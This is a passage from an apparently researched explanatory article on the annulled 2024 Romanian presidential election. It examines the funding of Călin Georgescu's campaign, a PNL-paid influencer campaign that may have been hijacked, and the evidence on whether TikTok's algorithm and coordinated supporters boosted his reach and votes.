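The indictment will not establish where the money came from. Prosecutors opened the original inquiry in December 2024 into voter bribery, money laundering, computer forgery and the promotion of fascist symbols, and later separated out the bribery allegations. In October 2025 the prosecutor general confirmed that his office had asked at least three foreign entities for help tracing the funding of Georgescu's campaign. President Nicușor Dan, who blames Russia for the wider influence operation, admitted that autumn that the authorities knew very little about the flow of funds or about Peșchir. The Constitutional Court made no finding of illegal foreign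 financing, though BlackSeaNews' *В Румынии судят спонсора пророссийского кандидата Джорджеску за подкуп избирателей* presents such financing as a key reason for the annulment.

Police detained Peșchir on 20 March 2025, and he spent about a month in custody. Romania Insider's *Romanian court keeps under preventive arrest financier of pro-Russian politician Georgescu* (2025) reported that an early appeal failed. He is now free pending trial at a court in Brașov and is presumed innocent.

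### FA Agency

The SRI also claimed that FA Agency had offered influencers €1,000 for each video promoting Georgescu. VSquare describes the agency as a South African firm and gives the price as up to $1,000. If the claim is true, somebody was buying promotion for Georgescu directly, which would be more incriminating than Peșchir's habit of rewarding people who already seemed to support him. But the claim does not establish how many influencers accepted or who was paying the agency, and investigators have not published a contract or a payment to confirm it.

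### The campaign that PNL paid for

In the weeks before the vote, about 130 influencers posted videos describing the qualities that Romania's next president should have, following a script that did not name a candidate. Commenters under the videos then named Călin Georgescu. The interior ministry, in its declassified note, and DFRLab, in its study of 12 December 2024, both treated the influencers' videos as part of his promotion. The ministry also compared the campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine.

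The investigative outlet Snoop.ro then reported that Romania's tax authority had found that PNL paid for the promotion. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) reports that the party had hired an agency, Kensington Communication, which picked the influencers. FameUp handled the payments. EDMO notes that influencers received the money in virtual wallets on the platform that did not show where it came from. Several disclosed that the videos were paid partnerships, but they could hardly have named the customer. *The TikTokers accused of triggering an election scandal* (BBC) reports that one influencer, Romeo, could not understand why his name had appeared in the declassified documents.

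The campaign's hashtag also changed, from #echilibrusiseriozitate ("balance and seriousness") to #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and uprightness"). PNL told Snoop.ro that someone had hijacked its campaign to support Georgescu. The change fits that explanation if whoever made it had Georgescu in mind, but a copywriter may also have just preferred the new wording, since the two slogans mean much the same and neither points to a particular politician.

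The script did not name a candidate, so anyone could have hijacked the campaign by commenting with a name, without access to the agency or to FameUp. Georgescu's volunteers were already following instructions about what to post, and TikTok found accounts leaving repetitive comments with his name. The paid comment network started too late to have contributed much to any hijacking.

The same result could have come about without a plan. A speech about an upright, serious leader who would put the country right suits an outsider better than it suits Ciucă, a former prime minister whose party was in government. Viewers who were already seeing Georgescu's videos may have thought of him. Accident and hijacking could also both have played a part, if a few enthusiasts noticed the resemblance and then told others to spread his name.

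It is much less likely that PNL meant to help Georgescu. The party had a conceivable motive, because Georgescu competed with George Simion for nationalist votes, and a weaker Simion might have improved Ciucă's chances of reaching the runoff. But it would have been foolish to fund such a plan through an agency, where the tax authority could find the payments. Ciucă finished only fifth. The payments are good evidence of who financed the videos, but little evidence of what PNL wanted beyond publicity for its own candidate.

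PNL's campaign was also fairly small. Its videos drew 2.4 million views, while the hashtag #calingeorgescu drew 73.2 million in seven days, according to a French government report that Weinglass cites. Kroet writes that PNL's campaign "ultimately led to the win" of Georgescu, a far stronger claim than these numbers support.

Snoop.ro's finding does more to undermine the interior ministry's account. The shared script, the missing name and the payments from an unknown source made the campaign look like a foreign operation, but a marketing brief from a Romanian party explains all three. Russian operatives may well have used similar methods in Ukraine, but companies also use them to advertise ordinary products. Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok* calls the cancelled vote a "forensic farce". That is too sweeping, because Peșchir's gifts and the fake comment accounts were real, but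 the criticism is fair for this campaign. The Constitutional Court relied on the ministry's note when it doubted Georgescu's claim of a zero budget, and at least some of the spending in that note had come from a rival party.

The case file published in 2026 partly supports PNL's version. Buciu reports on the request for Peșchir's arrest under a headline that describes the campaign for Ciucă as "diverted and adapted" to support Georgescu. This makes hijacking more plausible than a secret plan by PNL, but it doesn't show who diverted the campaign. Peșchir's trial may never establish that, because the 874 acts in the indictment are all gifts or cryptocurrency transfers.

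## Did TikTok's recommendation algorithm favour him?

TikTok's algorithm showed Georgescu's videos to a very large audience, but the public evidence doesn't show that it promoted them more than rivals' videos that got the same response from viewers. Campaigners tried to exploit the algorithm, and many people probably watched him because they liked him. People outside TikTok can't easily tell how much these efforts and his appeal each contributed to his reach.

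People who say the algorithm "favoured" Georgescu may mean that TikTok ranked his videos above equally popular videos from other candidates, or that campaigners manipulated a neutral system with coordinated comments, hashtags and reposts. The system may also have simply promoted his videos because users were really interested in them. More than one of these explanations can be true, since coordinated comments could win a video its first few thousand viewers and real interest could then spread it further.

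TikTok's internal records could help separate these explanations. If the algorithm preferred him, his videos would have reached more feeds than rivals' videos with similar watch times, likes and shares. If campaigners exploited the algorithm, bursts of coordinated activity would have come just before jumps in recommendations of his videos. If he benefited from real interest, users with no link to the campaign would have watched his videos to the end and searched for his name. Outsiders mostly see public totals of views, likes and comments, which would have risen in any of these cases.

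### The view counts

The most quoted figures come from Expert Forum, a Bucharest think tank. According to an Associated Press story that The Independent carried on 3 December 2024, it counted 92.8 million views for Georgescu's account, most of them from the previous few months, and another 52 million a week later. The story dates the later count to a few days before the vote. But Alliance4Europe's *Georgescu’s Unexpected Win* gives 98 million views between September and 18 November, and the same rise of 52 million over the next week. That week would have ended on 25 November, the day after the vote, so some of the extra views may have come from people looking up the surprise winner.

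The figure of 73.2 million views for #calingeorgescu comes from EDMO. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, repeats it in *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) but did not count the views itself. VIGINUM also used data from Exolyt, an analytics platform, to show that views and followers on Georgescu's account tripled between 10 and 24 November.

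| Who gave the figure | What it counts | Period | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Forum, cited by The Independent | Georgescu's account | Mainly the last few months before the count | 92.8 million |
| Expert Forum, cited by The Independent | Georgescu's account | One further week | 52 million |
| EDMO | Georgescu's posts | Up to the first round | 62.7 million |
| EDMO, cited by VIGINUM | Videos tagged #calingeorgescu | Seven days | 73.2 million |
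| DFRLab | Georgescu's total on TikTok | Published 12 December | 1.4 billion |

These figures measure different things. A hashtag total includes videos by anyone who used the tag, including critics, and DFRLab published its total almost three weeks after the vote. None of the figures shows how many people watched. Fifty-two million views would average about six for each of Romania's nine million TikTok users, but a much smaller group of enthusiasts could have accounted for most of them.

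The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, written for the defence council, reports a very sudden rise between 13 and 26 November. But it also says that the ministry had not identified an actual campaign of artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, the day of the first round, and that the surge to hundreds of millions of views came after 25 November. The SRI, by contrast, told the same council that a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok, had secured Georgescu's victory.

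The two agencies may have meant different things by amplification. The ministry may have meant only that it had found no automated inflation of views. Its note also described suspicious comments and paid influencers, so it was not claiming that everything before the vote was spontaneous. Still, any explanation of the result that relies on the largest view counts has to account for the ministry's dates, because views after 25 November can't have won votes on the 24th.

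### How campaigners could have exploited the feed

VIGINUM gives the fullest account of how the manipulation could have worked. Supporters posted videos with the same keywords and repeated those keywords in comments, often under popular videos and other candidates' posts. The algorithm registered this as a growing trend and recommended more videos about Georgescu, even to people who normally watched videos on other subjects.

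Some of TikTok's own statements support this explanation. According to a second SRI note cited by VIGINUM, TikTok told the Romanian authorities that accounts promoting Georgescu had not gained followers organically. TikTok also attributed the activity to coordinated volunteers. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that TikTok noticed something unusual.

VIGINUM did not measure how much the tactics changed users' feeds. It relied mainly on the declassified notes, TikTok's reports, outside researchers and the press, so its report isn't independent confirmation of the SRI's claims. The report also treats the influencer videos that PNL paid for as part of an operation for Georgescu. VIGINUM's own technical work was on FA Agency, the firm that had allegedly offered influencers money. It linked the firm's website to Gambling Media Group, which markets online casinos, and to a Ukrainian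 advertising agency called Zlodei. These links may help investigators find out who was buying videos, but they reveal little about the algorithm.

### Global Witness's test

Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, reports that the campaign group Global Witness tested the For You feed and found that it significantly favoured Georgescu over Elena Lasconi, his opponent in the planned runoff. Albert adds that it was still unclear how much of the gap came from malign actors and how much from ordinary users' behaviour.

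A test account shows what the algorithm recommends but not why. If supporters were posting ten times as many videos about Georgescu as about Lasconi, or viewers were watching the Georgescu videos for longer, even a neutral algorithm would show more of him.

The timing is a bigger problem for explaining the first round. After 24 November, Georgescu was the most discussed politician in Romania, and journalists, opponents and new supporters were all making videos about him. A test run then could find a strong tilt towards him even if the feed had been fairly balanced a week earlier. Researchers can't rerun the test on the feed that voters saw before the election.

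The results of TikTok audits are also fragile in general. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments with automated accounts that scrolled through 250 videos a session. When two accounts with identical settings ran at the same time, their feeds were only 10% alike by hashtag, compared with 35% in an earlier study. The results also depended heavily on the measure used. When two videos counted as similar if they shared even one hashtag, the feeds of comparable accounts were 80–90% alike.

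Mosnar and colleagues found that the results of one-off audits often hold only for a short time, and that audits of election content are particularly hard to repeat. They did not retest Global Witness's findings, so they have not refuted them. But if TikTok can show two identical accounts such different videos, researchers need many accounts and repeated runs before they can treat a gap between two candidates as reliable.

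Global Witness later reported similar results in other campaigns. It said TikTok was amplifying far-right content before the Romanian rerun in May 2025, when Georgescu was not on the ballot (Stuer, 2025, *Renew Europe raises alarm about allegations of TikTok algorithm bias*). In Poland, its test accounts saw five times as much content supporting the nationalist Karol Nawrocki as supporting the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

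If these results are right, the tilt probably wasn't specific to Georgescu. One possible explanation, given in Brussels Signal's article, is that provocative right-wing videos attract more likes, shares and comments. An algorithm that promotes videos with more of these responses would help nationalist candidates without anyone at TikTok intending it.

### Labels and decision 175D

The SRI accused TikTok of classing purely electoral posts from accounts promoting Georgescu as entertainment and showing them to a wide range of users without restriction, while it "massively filtered" other candidates' posts. If so, candidates who followed the marking rules lost reach and Georgescu gained by ignoring them, even though the algorithm had no preference for him as such.

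The SRI's claim that TikTok filtered rivals' posts because they were labelled as electoral material is plausible, but the agency published no reach figures or examples of filtered posts. Comparing the reach of labelled and unlabelled videos from the same candidate would be a good start. According to the interior ministry's note, however, TikTok failed to apply the labelling instructions to candidates and electoral material in general. If so, it could have filtered rivals' posts by label only if their own campaigns had added the labels.

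TikTok replied that it had classified every presidential candidate's account as political, which let it restrict features such as monetisation. This answers the charge about Georgescu's official account, which was under the same rules as the other candidates' accounts, but not the complaint about supporters' accounts, where much of the promotion took place.

On 20 November, shortly before the vote, the Central Electoral Bureau issued decision 175D, which ordered the removal of online electoral material showing Georgescu without the required identification code. The AEP sent the order to TikTok at 8 am the next day. TikTok confirmed at 1:47 pm on 22 November that it had removed the posts, but it had done so by blocking them only in Romania, so people in other countries could still watch and share them.

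The SRI says later checks found the content still available in Romania, even on election day. TikTok says it responded promptly to the authorities' requests. Both accounts could be true if TikTok blocked the posts it knew about while supporters uploaded altered copies, as the Propagator channel had taught them. A list of the links the authorities checked would show whether TikTok had missed the originals.

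The posts were blocked only in Romania, so Romanians abroad, who began voting on 22 November, could still see them. The order may even have helped Georgescu. Pop-Eleches (2024) argues in *Călin Georgescu’s unexpected rise changes Romanian politics* that it let him present himself as a victim of the "deep state". Georgescu told his supporters that the authorities were afraid of them.

TikTok's broader defence is that it fought manipulation throughout the campaign. It had 95 Romanian-speaking moderators, and it said on 6 December that it had blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania since September and removed more than seven million others. These numbers cover the whole Romanian platform, not just Georgescu's videos. They also don't show how many fake likes TikTok missed, or how long the ones it removed had influenced recommendations.

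Marcus Bösch, a German TikTok expert, told the broadcaster DW that he saw a glaring contradiction between such removals and TikTok's denial of covert interference. But people buy fake likes for many reasons besides politics, which weakens the contradiction. The SRI made the more damaging criticism that, based on TikTok's own data, the algorithm should have detected the coordination and restricted the accounts, but had not. If that is right, TikTok's safeguards failed, which is a different problem from an algorithm favouring one candidate.

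### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission can demand evidence that outside researchers can't get. It sent TikTok a formal request for information on 29 November 2024, and on 5 December ordered it to preserve data. On 17 December it opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess their risks to elections (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35).

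According to Albert, the investigation covers the risk that people manipulate TikTok's recommendations, and how TikTok handles political advertising and paid political content. It also examines whether TikTok took enough account of regional and linguistic aspects of national elections. Albert adds that KPMG, which audits TikTok's risk management in general, had said it lacked the information to form an opinion.

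The European Commission's investigation of TikTok over the election was still open in October 2026. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 8 October that TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). He announced no finding against TikTok in the election case. The Commission was still asking the company for large amounts of evidence and was also looking at other European elections, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

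A month later, the Commission made a preliminary finding against the For You feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation and body image, so it is not a ruling on Romania.

Even a finding against TikTok in the election case might not settle whether the algorithm favoured Georgescu. The Commission could decide that TikTok prepared badly for manipulation without determining how much manipulation affected what users saw, let alone how they voted.

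### Did the views become votes?

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. He would have missed the runoff if roughly one in six of his voters had stayed at home, so TikTok could have put him there even if it won him only a minority of his votes.

The SRI gave no evidence about individual voters to support its claim that the campaign had ensured Georgescu's victory. VIGINUM, which accepts that manipulation took place, says that a candidate's over-representation online is not enough to explain a vote for him. Ideally, researchers would have tracked what the same people saw on TikTok during the campaign and how their voting intentions changed. Comparing TikTok users with everyone else would be less convincing, since the two groups differ in age and many other ways.

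Georgescu did better among young voters. Muno (2024), in *Romania*, reports that just under a third of voters aged 18 to 24 chose him, compared with 23% of all voters. This is consistent with a TikTok effect, but young people may also be more willing to vote for an outsider.

Some of his voters denied that TikTok had influenced them. Carmen Ioan, a 46-year-old flower shop worker, said she had voted for him because he was "a family guy", according to Fortune (2024). Such denials are weak evidence because people often don't know what shaped their opinions. Ioan, for example, may have got her impression of him from a video.

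The best survey evidence points to protest voting. Pop-Eleches surveyed 2,100 people online between 15 and 21 November. Georgescu's supporters were less satisfied than other voters with the economy, democracy and efforts against corruption, and they trusted parliament and parties less. Lasconi's supporters were also unusually dissatisfied, though less so, and disagreed with Georgescu's supporters on Ukraine and the EU.

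Discontent helps explain why outsiders did well, but not why so many nationalist voters chose Georgescu over George Simion, who was much better known. TikTok could explain part of that, since people need to hear of a protest candidate before they can vote for him. Many voters must have found Georgescu some other way than through the only televised debate between several candidates, on 19 November, because he did not take part in it. Pop-Eleches's published survey results cover attitudes, not what people had watched, so they can't be used to test whether TikTok made the difference.

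The exit polls suggest that Georgescu's surge was smaller than it looked. They put him third, seven to nine points behind Ciolacu, but he finished almost four points ahead of Ciolacu. Exit polls question people who have just voted, so a last-minute change of mind can't explain the error. They left out voters abroad, but Pop-Eleches says this accounts for only part of the gap. Pollsters were probably missing some of Georgescu's supporters. If they had also missed them earlier in November, his support rose less than the polls showed, and TikTok can account for only that smaller rise.

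Romanians abroad cast a record 821,000 votes, and about 40% of them, roughly 330,000, went to Georgescu. Those votes made up 15% of his total, and he won the remaining votes, about 1.8 million, at home.

The diaspora and TikTok explanations overlap, however. Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* found 48 TikTok advertisements that mentioned or promoted Georgescu, despite the platform's ban on political advertising. Most seemed to target Romanians abroad, and together they reached at least 300,000 users, mainly just before and after the first round. Advertisers pay for that exposure, so it isn't evidence that the recommendation algorithm favoured him. Pop-Eleches also notes that people posted pictures of ballots marked for Georgescu once voting abroad had begun, which may have made him look like the protest candidate with the best chance.

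Other platforms may have played a part. Albert cites an investigation by CheckFirst, a research group, that found similar coordinated campaigns aimed at Romanians on Meta's platforms. Many Orthodox priests also reportedly promoted Georgescu offline, in Romania and abroad, although the head of the Church had warned them to stay neutral. RevDem's *The Rise of Călin Georgescu, Romania’s Neo-Legionary Presidential Candidate* (2024) accepts that TikTok mattered but argues that explanations centred on it overlook his years of building a political career.
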